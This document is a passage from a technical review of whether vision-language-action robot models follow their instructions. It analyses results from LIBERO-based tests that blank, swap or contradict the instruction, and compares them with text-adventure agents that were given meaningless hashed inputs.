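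The failure also shows that a scene with one task does not reveal the goal to every agent. A person who sees a spoon beside a towel might guess what the tester wants, but a robot trained on recordings from many other kitchens had not practised a task at this table and apparently could not work one out without instructions.

Training a robot without instructions estimates how well it can do the tasks from the scene alone. A high score shows that a robot can do the benchmark's tasks without being told what they are. A low score may mean that the scene doesn't reveal the goal, or that the network learned badly, as in ALFRED. Neither score shows whether a robot trained with instructions uses them, because that robot is a different network and may have learned to depend on words it didn't need.

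### Blanking the instruction at test time

Learning about the normal robot requires experimenting on that robot directly. The easiest experiment is to give it an empty instruction and change nothing else, which requires no new training.

A VLA is usually not trained on empty instructions, and its training does not determine how it responds to an instruction that was never paired with the scene. The robot may behave as usual, or it may move aimlessly and pick up nothing.

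The result is easier to interpret when the robot succeeds. A robot that puts the soup in the basket without an instruction did not need one, but a robot that fails may have done so because it depended on the meaning of the sentence or because the input was unfamiliar.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded LIBERO's instructions in *LIBERO-Plus* and found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, a small drop compared with the one from changing the robot's starting pose. The model might have understood the new wording, matched a few keywords or hardly used the instruction at all. They then blanked the instruction and favoured the last explanation, because the model's score on the Object suite was largely unchanged. They describe it as behaving more like a vision-action model. That may be true on Object, but the 15.6-point drop after rewording shows that the model did not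 completely ignore its instructions.

Fei and colleagues also report that the score fell substantially only on Long, and suggest that long tasks force a model to attend to language. This is hard to reconcile with Goal, where a model without the instruction can score at most 10%, so the score should have collapsed.

Later tests of the same model found just that. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) blanked the instructions of three VLAs, using the versions their developers had released for LIBERO. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.1%, π₀.₅ 51.7% and π₀ 18.5%. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did the same with five VLAs as part of a larger study of their internals. The table compares their results with the blind ceilings and with the robot that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions. With normal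 instructions, every model here scored at least 83% in each suite shown.

| Model | Tested by | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated blind ceiling | | 100% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Trained without instructions | Lian and colleagues | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blanked | Fang and colleagues | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blanked | Grant and colleagues | 58.0% | 96.0% | 12.0% | |
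| π₀.₅, blanked | Fang and colleagues | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π₀.₅, blanked | Grant and colleagues | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5.8% | 56.6% |
| X-VLA, blanked | Grant and colleagues | 48.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, blanked | Grant and colleagues | | 70.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| π₀, blanked | Fang and colleagues | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| SmolVLA, blanked | Grant and colleagues | | 0.0% | | |

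No model does appreciably better than 10% on Goal. The 12% score comes from 50 runs, so it is one more success than 10% would be. OpenVLA-OFT's 85.0% on Long also counts against the idea that long tasks make a model use the instruction.

In the tests by Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT's scores are close to those of the robot that never had instructions. The model therefore barely needs its instructions on Object and Long, so its usual scores on those suites are not evidence that it follows them.

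In the other suites, the models' scores vary widely. On Object they range from zero to 98.2%, although every model gets the same images and those images are enough to identify the task. The two groups also got different results for π₀.₅ on Object, 56.6% and 31.6%. Their set-ups differed (Grant and colleagues started every run of a task from the same arrangement of objects, for example), but nobody has shown which difference was responsible. Scores with the instruction blanked seem to be less stable than a single figure in a table suggests.

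### Why π₀ did so badly

Fang and colleagues write that all three of their models keep high performance without language. That is a fair description of OpenVLA-OFT, but π₀ fell from an average of 94.2% to 18.5%. The details of the scores make it doubtful that π₀ follows instructions and OpenVLA-OFT doesn't.

On Goal, the score of a robot given no instruction is the average of its chances of completing each of the ten tasks, so ten times the score is the average number of those tasks it completes per run. This number is 1 for OpenVLA-OFT (10 × 10.0%) and, in the tests by Fang and colleagues, 1.02 for π₀.₅. Both models probably pick one of the familiar tasks and carry it out competently. For π₀ the number is 0.34, so it completed none of the ten tasks in about two out of three runs.

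A robot that only lacked information about which task to do would still have done something recognisable. π₀ may have switched between tasks where ten of them begin at the same table, but this cannot explain its 26.8% on Object, where each scene has only one practised task. Either π₀ had learned to wait for an instruction even when the scene made it redundant, or the blank input disrupted its movements.

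In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for disruption. They fine-tuned π₀ and π₀.₅ on LIBERO and then damaged the instructions in several ways. In the table, "heaviest masking" means they replaced most of the words with a placeholder.

| Instruction at test time | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Words in random order | 89.4% | 95.2% |
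| "Do something" | 26.3% | 46.9% |
| Blank | 25.2% | 50.1% |
| Heaviest masking | 7.8% | 55.5% |

π₀ scored 7.8% with a mostly masked instruction and 25.2% with a blank one. Missing information cannot explain the difference, because the masked instruction keeps an occasional word and so contains at least as much information as the blank. The strange input must have impaired π₀ in some other way, which makes it likely that a blank instruction impairs it too. π₀.₅ did slightly better with the masked instruction than with the blank one, as expected.

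The command "do something" is an ordinary English request that gives no clue about the task, so it tests whether the models score poorly on a blank instruction just because it has no words. Both models scored about the same with it as with a blank, so the low scores do not come from how the software handles an empty instruction. But the robots had not trained with "do something" either, so the low scores could still come from confusion at an unfamiliar instruction rather than reliance on the meaning of instructions. A better control would be a sentence that appeared with every task throughout training, because it would be familiar but carry no information about the task.

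A drop in score when the instruction is withheld does not show that a robot understands how the words fit together. Shuffling the words hardly changed the models' scores, and when there are only a few familiar tasks, the vocabulary alone is often enough to tell them apart. A robot can therefore need the instruction only to identify the task. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, LIBERO allows a network to use the sentence to select a memorised movement.

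Zhan and colleagues also found that changes in training can raise π₀'s blanked score even when the scenes stay the same. Training on many paraphrases of each instruction raised the score from 25.2% to 41.9%. A method that exaggerates the difference between the robot's predictions with and without the instruction raised it to 63.4%. The second increase is odd, because a blank instruction should leave no difference to exaggerate. It probably comes from how they trained this version, perhaps with some blank instructions included. The scenes therefore contained enough information to score at least 63.4% without the instruction, and the original π₀'s score underestimates the blind ceiling.

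Watching what a robot does without an instruction is often more informative than counting its successes. Fang and colleagues mapped where π₀.₅ closed its gripper over 50 runs of pick-and-place tasks. Without an instruction, it still went mostly to the object it had been trained to pick up in that scene. This supports the idea that π₀.₅ has a default task. Similar maps for π₀ would show whether it reaches for the right object but fails to grasp it, or never reaches at all.

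### What happens inside the models

Grant and colleagues tested whether VLAs use their instructions by examining the models' internal activity as well as their scores. Besides blanking the prompt (the instruction as the network receives it), they replaced the target object's name with a wrong one and put "do not" in front of the task description. They used LIBERO and MetaWorld, a collection of 50 simulated tasks at several levels of difficulty.

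Their main conclusion is that the models encode the prompt but use it only when the scene does not reveal the goal. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, identified the kind of prompt each model had received with over 99% accuracy, even when different prompts produced much the same behaviour. Information about the prompt therefore reaches the later parts of the network, so a robot that ignores the prompt is not doing so because that information was lost earlier.

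This result is modest, though, because a blank prompt, a normal one and one beginning with "do not" differ in length and vocabulary. A probe could separate them even if the network encoded nothing about their meaning. It would be more interesting to know whether the network represents the requested behavior, and whether that representation affects the movements.

Most of the evidence that the models use the prompt only in ambiguous scenes comes from comparing suites. Without a prompt, π₀.₅ scored 31.6% on Object and 5.8% on Goal. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, scored 82% on easy MetaWorld tasks and 41% on hard ones. Grant and colleagues point out that every model they tested on both benchmarks did at least twice as well where the scene gave clear cues.

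The LIBERO comparison is convincing, because one can count the tasks at the Goal table. The MetaWorld comparison is weaker, because its difficulty levels do not directly measure how many goals a scene allows. Even with the correct prompt, SmolVLA scored 85% on the easy tasks and 62% on the hard ones, so part of the difference comes from task difficulty. Without it, the model kept 96% of its score on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones. That is still a real difference, but a strange input may also disrupt difficult movements more easily.

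SmolVLA is also the clearest exception to the general pattern. On LIBERO's Object suite, it succeeded in 89.2% of runs with the correct prompt and in none of 500 runs without a prompt. In a smaller test, it failed all 12 runs with an empty, single-token or irrelevant prompt and passed 11 of 12 with the correct one. Removing the prompt had hardly affected the MetaWorld version on easy tasks. The two versions have the same design, so how well a model performs without a prompt must depend on its training as well as its architecture. The LIBERO result also contradicts the rule that models use language only when the scene is ambiguous, which predicts that SmolVLA would do well on Object without a prompt.

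Grant and colleagues also tried to restore the robot's performance when the prompt was blank. They recorded the activity in the part of π₀.₅ that processes images and language while the robot performed a task with the correct prompt, then copied this recording into the network during a run with no prompt. Success rose from 6% to 80% on Goal and from 22% to 70% on Object, so the part of the network that produces movements evidently still works when the prompt is blank. But the recording contains both the identity of the task and the ordinary activity that any familiar sentence produces, and the experiment does not show which of these the robot had been missing.

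In the "do not" test, Grant and colleagues told π₀.₅ not to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 when they asked for it normally. They conclude that the model does not follow the meaning of its instructions. The result shows that it did not follow this instruction, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignores language altogether, because the sentence still names the right objects. A robot that looks only at the scene would behave this way, and so would a robot that picks out "bowl" and "plate" and ignores the other words. Wanna and colleagues found that the training collections contain almost no instructions with the word "not", so π₀.₅ probably had little chance to learn how the word should affect a robot's movements.

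Wrong object names help to separate these cases because they keep the familiar form of an instruction but change its content. In these runs, success still meant completing the original task. On Object, X-VLA scored 60% with no prompt and between 60% and 90% with a wrong name, which again suggests that a blank prompt lowers performance partly by removing the usual form of the input.

GR00T N1.5 behaved differently. On Object it scored 70% with no prompt and 50% with a wrong name, and on Long it scored 67% and 47%. The scenes in these suites nearly always show which task to do, and GR00T could often do it unprompted. Since its scores were 20 points lower with a wrong name than with no prompt, the wording must have some effect even where GR00T does not need it. The scores alone do not show whether it went for the object named in the prompt or failed to complete its usual task.

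## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the scene

A swapped instruction asks for a different feasible task in an unchanged scene. For example, if a robot has learned to put soup in a basket at a table that also holds a carton of milk, an experimenter can set up the same table and tell it to "put the milk in the basket". This avoids the main weakness of blanking, which is that a robot may fail because an empty input disrupts it. The new instruction is an ordinary sentence, and the robot may even have trained on it at another table.

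The robot's behaviour is also more informative. If it fetches the milk, the instruction has changed what it did. If it fetches the soup, it is doing its default task (the one it does when the instruction has no influence), and its cameras and arm evidently work. If it does neither, the result is harder to interpret, since the robot may have reached for the milk and dropped it, or wavered between the two. A success rate counts both fetching the soup and doing neither as failures, so the better experiments also record which task the robot did.

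### Swaps between practised tasks

Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π₀.₅, some with ordinary instructions and the rest with swapped ones. Each swapped episode combined the starting position of one LIBERO task with the instruction of another task that was possible in the same scene. They checked the goal conditions of every task and recorded whichever task the robot completed first.

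The ten tasks in the Goal suite share a table, so each task allows nine swaps. With five starting positions per swap, the suite has 450 runs for each wording of the instruction. Each scene in the Object suite contains five other items that the robot has practised picking up elsewhere, so it allows five swaps. The Spatial suite allows none, because all ten of its tasks end with a bowl on the plate.

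The table gives the share of Goal runs in which the robot did the task in the swapped instruction.

| Wording of the swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% |

When the instruction was unreadable, each robot performed a default task, which for OpenVLA-OFT was turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. The bottom row is therefore close to the suite's blind ceiling of 10%.

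The Object suite gave the opposite result for OpenVLA-OFT. The model did the scene's usual task in 97–100% of swapped runs and the requested task in 0–1%, even when the request was a sentence from its training that named another item in view. These figures come from networks that each trained on one suite, so the Object network might never have learned to use words. But a single network trained on all four suites showed the same pattern, following 98% of swapped instructions in Goal and none in Object, so its use of the instruction depended on the scene.

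π₀.₅ did the requested task in 28% of Object swaps, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Xie and Alanwar conclude that one way of training makes a robot drop a redundant instruction completely, while the other leaves the instruction with enough influence to interfere when it conflicts with the scene.

Some of the 42% may have a simpler explanation. Swaps in Object are less clean than swaps in Goal, because the robot has practised picking up the milk only from where it stood in its own scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that π₀.₅ went to the place where the named object had been in training, which would count as doing neither task. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related check on two models trained on LIBERO. When a new instruction redirected the models between two positions where they had practised picking up targets, they followed it in 99–100% of runs. With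 other positions, one model followed it in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. So an instruction can select a movement that these robots have already learned, but it rarely sends the arm to a new place.

### New tasks in familiar scenes

A robot's owner will sooner or later ask for something that nobody demonstrated. In February 2026, Fang and colleagues published LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), a benchmark of 50 such requests in LIBERO's scenes. Each model attempts each task 50 times. The tasks form four suites:

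- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different item from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for several steps with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks, "out of distribution") involves objects that the models never met while training on LIBERO.

The benchmark measures grounding, the share of runs in which the gripper touches the target object, and success, the share in which the robot finishes the task. Fang and colleagues score both twice, once for the requested task ("faithful") and once for the task the robot practised in that scene ("biased"). The table shows success rates, with faithful before the slash and biased after it.

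| Model | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 80.7% | 0.0 / 97.6% | 0.2 / 54.4% | 0.1 / 81.7% | 0.4 / 78.6% |
| π₀ | 34.4 / 19.1% | 0.0 / 45.0% | 1.1 / 63.1% | 2.7 / 52.9% | 9.6 / 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 24.4 / 56.9% | 5.8 / 66.8% | 15.8 / 50.4% | 6.9 / 69.6% | 13.2 / 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 3.2 / 58.9% | 0.0 / 50.2% | 47.6 / 9.1% | 4.4 / 38.8% | 13.8 / 39.3% |

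On average, every model did the old task more often than the one it was asked to do, and OpenVLA-OFT did the old task almost every time. But π₀ did the requested task more often than the old one in CF-Spatial, and X-VLA did it about five times as often as the old one in CF-Long. Fang and colleagues describe X-VLA's failures as similar to those of the other models, but nearly all of its 13.8% average comes from CF-Long, so the average is a poor guide to how it behaves in any particular scene.

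The grounding scores are higher than the task success rates. π₀.₅ touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs but finished the requested task in only 13.2%. In many of the runs where it touched the object but didn't finish, the robot may have followed the instruction to the right object and then failed to complete the task. Some of the touches may also have been accidental.

For OpenVLA-OFT, the results on Object scenes agree closely with those of Xie and Alanwar, but for π₀.₅ they do not. Its rates for the requested and the usual task were 28% and 30% in their tests, compared with 5.8% and 66.8% in LIBERO-CF and 11.5% and 69.5% in *Encoded but Not in Control*. This may be because the groups did not all use the same fine-tuned version of π₀.₅, and Xie and Alanwar's came from a different software library, LeRobot, although the sets of swaps also differed. A measurement of how well π₀.₅ follows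 instructions therefore seems to apply only to the fine-tuned version tested.

*Encoded but Not in Control* adds three models to the comparison: GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as movements. In Object scenes, the three models did the requested task in at most 1.3% of runs and the usual one in 84–95%, so learning to predict video did not fix the problem. Linear probes could still recover the requested object almost perfectly from the internal activity of π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7. But the probes read that activity at the positions where the instruction's words had entered the network, so they show only that the word "milk" was still represented there. The network may not have connected the word with the carton.

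Hou and Zhao made a similar comparison with LangGap's 59 new tasks, running each one 20 times. π₀.₅ succeeded in 93.8% of runs on LIBERO's official tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 223 of 760 | 29.3% |
| The destination | 13 | 0 of 260 | 0% |
| Which of two identical bowls to move | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
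| The action (opening a drawer) | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |

The rates also vary widely within each row. Nine of the 11 successes with the second bowl came from one task. The robot opened the middle drawer in 65% of runs and the bottom drawer in none. In Spatial scenes, it succeeded in only 3 of 160 runs when the instruction named a ramekin or a cookie box instead of the bowl. In Goal and Object scenes, it succeeded in more than a third of runs when the instruction named a different object.

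Hou and Zhao conclude from the 260 failures that π₀.₅ almost completely ignores the destination given in an instruction, but a success rate alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

### Inability or neglect

The main objection to tests with new tasks is that a robot might respond to the word "stove" but be unable to move a bowl there if it has only ever moved a bowl to a plate. The objection has some merit, because these robots cope badly with small changes even when the instruction stays the same. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the success of OpenVLA and π₀ fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and π₀.₅ tolerated only about twice that distance.

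Replacing the instruction with one for another task the robot has practised mostly avoids the problem. In the Goal suite, the robot has practised every task at the same table, and it nearly always follows the new instruction. In Object scenes, the swap only partly avoids the problem because the requested item is in an unfamiliar position.

Counting how often a robot completes the usual task helps when the request is new, because a robot that reached for the ramekin and fumbled would normally leave the usual task undone. OpenVLA-OFT completed the usual task in 78.6% of LIBERO-CF runs. It may have had no movement for the new request and fallen back on the nearest one it had, but the instruction still did not stop it from doing something nobody had asked for.

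Fang and colleagues also removed the familiar object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Finished the requested task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π₀ | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π₀.₅ | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

The robots could therefore do the requested task in at least 40% of runs, and the presence of the familiar object halved that rate. This is good evidence that inability does not explain all the failures. But 60% of runs still failed with the familiar object gone, so inability probably explains many of them. The improvement also does not show that the robots used the words of the instruction, since a robot that picks up whatever is left on the table would improve too.

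Some requests require no new skill, only that the robot stop earlier than it did in training. In one real-robot test, Fang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked only for the apple, the robot frequently added the banana too.

LangGap has no such control. Hou and Zhao confirmed that the new tasks were physically possible, but not that π₀.₅ had learned the movements, and they recorded only whether each run succeeded. In the 260 runs with a new destination, the robot may have put the bowl in its usual place or dropped it on the way to the stove.

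There is indirect evidence for neglect. π₀.₅ was trained to put a bowl on the stove and on the cabinet in the Goal suite. Xie and Alanwar found that it follows nearly all swapped instructions there, so it can use words for destinations, at least at that table. In LIBERO-CF's Spatial scenes, it did the usual task in 56.9% of runs. It is reasonable to guess that many of the 260 failures ended with the bowl in its usual place. Rerunning them with the original tasks' success checks would show how many did.

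### Asking for each object in turn

Li and colleagues designed ManipScope, published in November 2026, largely to distinguish models that cannot carry out an instruction from models that ignore it. It tests twelve models trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten of its scenes contain two to four candidate objects, such as a red, a green and a blue block. The experimenters ask for each candidate in turn, restoring exactly the same starting state each time. They record which candidate the robot first moves by at least 5 centimetres, so choosing the right object counts even if the robot then drops it.

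A robot follows its instructions in a starting state only if it chooses correctly every time. With S starting states and k candidates, the score is

P = (1/S) Σ_s (c_{s,1} × c_{s,2} × … × c_{s,k}),

where c_{s,j} is 1 if the robot moves candidate j first when asked for it in state s, and 0 otherwise. A robot that always takes the red block would be right a third of the time on an ordinary test with three blocks, but it scores zero here, because its answers for green and blue are wrong and the product is zero. A robot that chooses at random is right with probability 1/k each time, and right all k times with probability k⁻ᵏ. This is 25% for two candidates, 3.7% for three and 0.4% for four, or 16% on average over the ten scenes.

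Li and colleagues left two models out of the pooled results, one because it had trained on task names instead of sentences, and the other because it almost never completed the tasks it had practised. The remaining ten followed every instruction in 39 of 1,000 starting states, or 3.9%. They did worse than random choice because in 68% of the states they moved the same object whatever the instruction, which random choice would do in 33%. An agent that uses the language model GPT-6 to control the robot through software tools followed every instruction in 44 of 50 states, so the instructions were clear enough and possible to carry out.

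These preferences can make an ordinary score look like skill or a lack of it. The ten models moved the smaller of two blocks first in 89 of 100 runs when told to, but moved the larger one first in only 8 of 100 when told to do that. With one fixed instruction per scene, the success rate was 77.0% in the scene where the smaller block was the target. It was 1.2% in a scene where the target was the block on a plate, but the robots preferred the block beside the plate.

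Several controls check whether inability explains the low scores. Nine of the ten models completed at least nine of the ten related training tasks in 70% or more of runs. Excluding every model-scene pair in which the model was weak at a related task lowered the overall score slightly, to 3.1%.

Li and colleagues then repeated the test in unmodified training scenes. The robots had been trained to arrange or stack three coloured blocks, so they could move all three, but the demonstrations always started with red. When asked to pick up the blue block, five of the six models in this test moved the red one first in 99 of 100 runs and never moved the blue one first. Four of the five usually went on to complete the arrangement they had been trained on. Before running a similar task with blocks of different sizes, the researchers predicted that the robots would start with the smallest block, as the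 demonstrations do. When asked for the largest, eight models moved the smallest first in 145 of 160 runs and the largest first in one.

This nearly rules out a lack of manual skill, though the robots had not practised starting with the blue block. The instruction was also new. In training, each of these tasks had a single goal and its instructions were paraphrases of that goal, so nobody had asked these robots to choose between blocks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could also move the wrong object because it misperceived the candidates. Still, the training data did not make failure inevitable. LingBot-VA and π₀.₅ reportedly trained on the same demonstrations, and in the scene with three colours, LingBot-VA followed every instruction in all ten starting states and π₀.₅ did so in six. Both did poorly when the instruction picked out an object by its size or position.

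A separate experiment with a red and a blue object shows that success rates on single trials can be misleading. Motus, a model that generates a video of the predicted outcome while it acts, succeeded in 40% of individual trials. But when the researchers asked for each of the two objects in the same layout, it followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs, compared with 29 of 40 for π₀.₅. All 77 of Motus's readable videos showed the object that it later touched, which was the wrong one in 46 cases. These errors therefore came from targeting the wrong object from the start, not from inaccurate arm movements.

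### Changing the instruction partway through

A robot that follows its instruction at the start of a task may not follow a new one later. *DeRail* (2026) describes experiments in which robots that have mastered two tasks begin one and then receive the instruction for the other. When the instruction changed, the experimenters discarded any movements the model had already planned. The table gives the success rate on the second task in LIBERO's Goal scene, by the time step at which the instruction changed.

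| Model | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π₀ | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

We would expect this from the information bound, since the images leave less and less uncertainty about the task once the arm starts moving. In the demonstrations, a gripper that gets close to an object nearly always picks it up.

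Again, the robot may simply be unable to comply, because no demonstration shows the arm abandoning a half-finished reach. *DeRail* reports two results that make this less likely. For some images, the model predicted almost identical movements under four different instructions. If the model plans the same movement whatever the instruction, the problem arises before its skill is tested. The researchers also trained a robot on the instruction "remain still", which takes no skill to follow, and gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. The robot often kept moving, especially when the gripper was already close to an object.

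### Instructions that contradict the scene

Other experiments give an instruction that the scene makes impossible to follow. Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, then told a robot to put the dressing in the basket. The robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing and put nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It followed nearly the same path in both cases, and also when the dressing was present but the instruction was "xxx". These examples are illustrations rather than measured rates, but they suggest that the robot was repeating a memorised movement and neglecting both the current image and the words.

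LIBERO-PRO also includes a test with changed tasks, on which scores fall from above 90% to near zero. That test can add new objects along with new goals, so its scores do not isolate the effect of the instruction.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a whole benchmark of contradictions called ICBench. It keeps the scenes of 30 LIBERO tasks and alters each instruction in one of four ways:

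- It gives the object a false attribute ("the white bowl" when the only bowls are black).
- It gives the destination a false attribute ("the black plate").
- It does both.
- It changes the spatial relation to an impossible one (putting the wine bottle "under" the cabinet).

Their Linguistic Grounding Score is the success rate with the normal instruction ℓ minus the rate at which the robot still completes the original task with the contradictory instruction ℓ̃:

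LGS(ℓ̃) = SR(ℓ) − SR(ℓ̃).

A score near zero means the contradiction made no difference. A robot that never completes the task under a contradictory instruction gets the highest possible score.

OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀.₅ mostly performed as usual. The success rate was at least 90% in 31 of the 36 combinations of model, suite and contradiction, and no score was higher than 19.4 points. Zhang and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness" and conclude that the models rely on visual input and give language little weight.

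The results on the Goal suite do not fit that description. A robot that ignored its instruction there would complete about 10% of tasks, but these robots completed 76–98%. They must have used the rest of the sentence to pick the right task from ten, while disregarding the word that made the instruction impossible. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports a similar pattern. π₀.₅ scored 81.5% on Goal after the experimenters replaced object names with random nouns, but only 11.7% when they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. The list of names to replace omitted "stove" and "wine", and words such as "middle" and "turn on" also stayed in place. The remaining words were often enough to select a memorised movement, as Chen and colleagues' account of LIBERO would predict.

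It is also unclear what a robot should do with such an instruction. If someone asks for the white bowl and the only bowls are black, handing over a black one may be what they want. A colleague might also point out that there is no white bowl or ask what they meant, but a VLA can do neither because it outputs only movements. ICBench counts every failure as correct, so a robot that fails because of an unusual adjective scores the same as one that detects the contradiction.

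Zhang and colleagues also showed the problem on a real arm that had learned to put a blue cube into an open drawer. Under contradictory instructions, π₀ frequently put the cube in the drawer anyway. After they adjusted the network to give the words more weight, the arm hovered or grasped at nothing, which they counted as a deserved failure. It may have been one, but the arm's behaviour doesn't show whether it was refusing or malfunctioning. A contradictory instruction has a right answer only if the robot has a way to decline and the success check counts declining as correct.

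### Swaps on real robots

Two groups have tried feasible swaps on physical robots. *Encoded but Not in Control* tested robots in six scenes, each with six objects, where the task was to put the named object in a basket. When the instruction named a different object from the practised one, π₀.₅ put the named object in the basket in 5.8% of trials and the practised one in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. The neglect of changed instructions seen in simulators therefore also occurs on physical robots.

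The robot tested by Fang and colleagues did much better. They trained π₀.₅ on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and, in the scenes below, one demonstration of each alternative. They then gave each instruction ten times and noted what the robot went for.

| Practised task | Request | Went for the requested object | Went for the practised object | Went for the third object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
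| Pick up the Coke | Sprite | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the Coke | Fanta | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick up the tape | Mustard | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pick up the tape | Pringles | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up the middle cup | Left cup | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Pick up the middle cup | Right cup | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Pick up the can on the table | Can on the plate | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up the can on the table | Can in the bowl | 5 | 0 | 5 |

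The single demonstrations may have helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation. In another scene, the same kind of robot picked up a Rubik's Cube in 50% of trials and a basketball in 60%, with no demonstration of either. Its earlier training on many objects probably helped it respond to their names.

With only ten trials per request, the exact numbers are rough, but the mistakes clearly differ in kind. The three cups were identical, so the robot could tell them apart only by position, and it mostly took the practised one. With the cans, it never chose the practised one. It instead confused the plate with the bowl, so these errors are not evidence of a default task.

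A success rate would have hidden these differences. The robot succeeded in one of ten trials with the left cup and two of ten with the Pringles, but it usually failed for different reasons. In eight of the cup trials, it picked up the wrong cup. With the Pringles, it went for the right object eight times but failed to pick it up in six of them.

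## Games without word meanings, without stated goals, and with rules that must be read

Experimenters can change a game in ways that would be hard with a robot at a table. They can replace every word with a code, leave the player to find out what counts as winning, or set new rules for every round. These changes test different abilities, and most of the resulting scores don't depend on what the player was asked to do.

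### Text adventures in code

In a text adventure such as Zork I, the player reads a description of a place, types a command like "move rug" and reads what happens. The game awards points for progress. Researchers have used these games to test language understanding because everything the player perceives and does is text. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) removed the meaning from the words to check whether an agent needed to understand them. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the agent was a small network that trained separately on each game.

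The agent's name is DRRN, short for Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network. At every turn, the game software gives it a list of the commands that would have some effect. One part of the network converts the description o into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for each command a. A further part combines the two into a value Q(o, a), which estimates how many points the agent can still expect if it gives that command. The agent favours commands with high values. After each move, training shifts Q(o, a) toward

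r + γ max Q(o′, a′),

where r is the number of points just earned, o′ is the next description, the maximum is over the next commands a′, and γ discounts later points. Over many playthroughs, the commands that lead up to a reward gain value too.

For the comparison, Yao and colleagues removed the parts of the network that read text. A hash function turned each text into an integer, which seeded a random number generator, and the rest of the network received the resulting list of numbers. The same text always gave the same numbers, but changing a single word gave unrelated ones. To this agent, moving the rug in Zork's living room was something like giving command 0x3a04 in situation 0x6fc. Another version of the agent read the commands normally but saw only the name of its location.

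They trained each version three times on each of 12 games. The table gives average scores over the last 100 playthroughs for the six games in which the normal and hashed agents differed.

| Game | Maximum | Normal text | Hash codes | Location name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deephome | 300 | 57 | 58 | 8.5 |
| Inhumane | 90 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 12.4 |
| Library | 30 | 15.7 | 17 | 12.8 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
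| Pentari | 70 | 26.5 | 51.9 | 21.7 |
| Zork I | 350 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 29 |
| Average share of maximum, all 12 games | | 21% | 25% | 12% |

The hashed agent has the higher average, but most of the difference comes from Pentari, so it is safer to say the two did about equally well. Neither did very well, and both earned only about a tenth of the points in Zork I. The experiment shows that DRRN gained nothing from the meaning of the words, but it doesn't show that a player could finish Zork without understanding English.

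The agent could manage without word meanings because it trained and tested on the same game, which hardly varied between playthroughs. The list of commands was short, and the running score showed when a command had been useful. An agent can then memorise which command to use in each situation, and it only has to recognise the situation when it comes up again. The agent that saw only location names scored poorly because it could not tell apart different situations in the same place, such as the living room before and after the player moves the rug. Scores fell when the games' chance events varied between playthroughs, but the normal and hashed agents both still scored about 17% of the maximum.

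The text in a text adventure describes the scene but doesn't tell the player what goal to pursue. The running score made such an instruction unnecessary, and it turned out to make understanding the scene largely unnecessary too.

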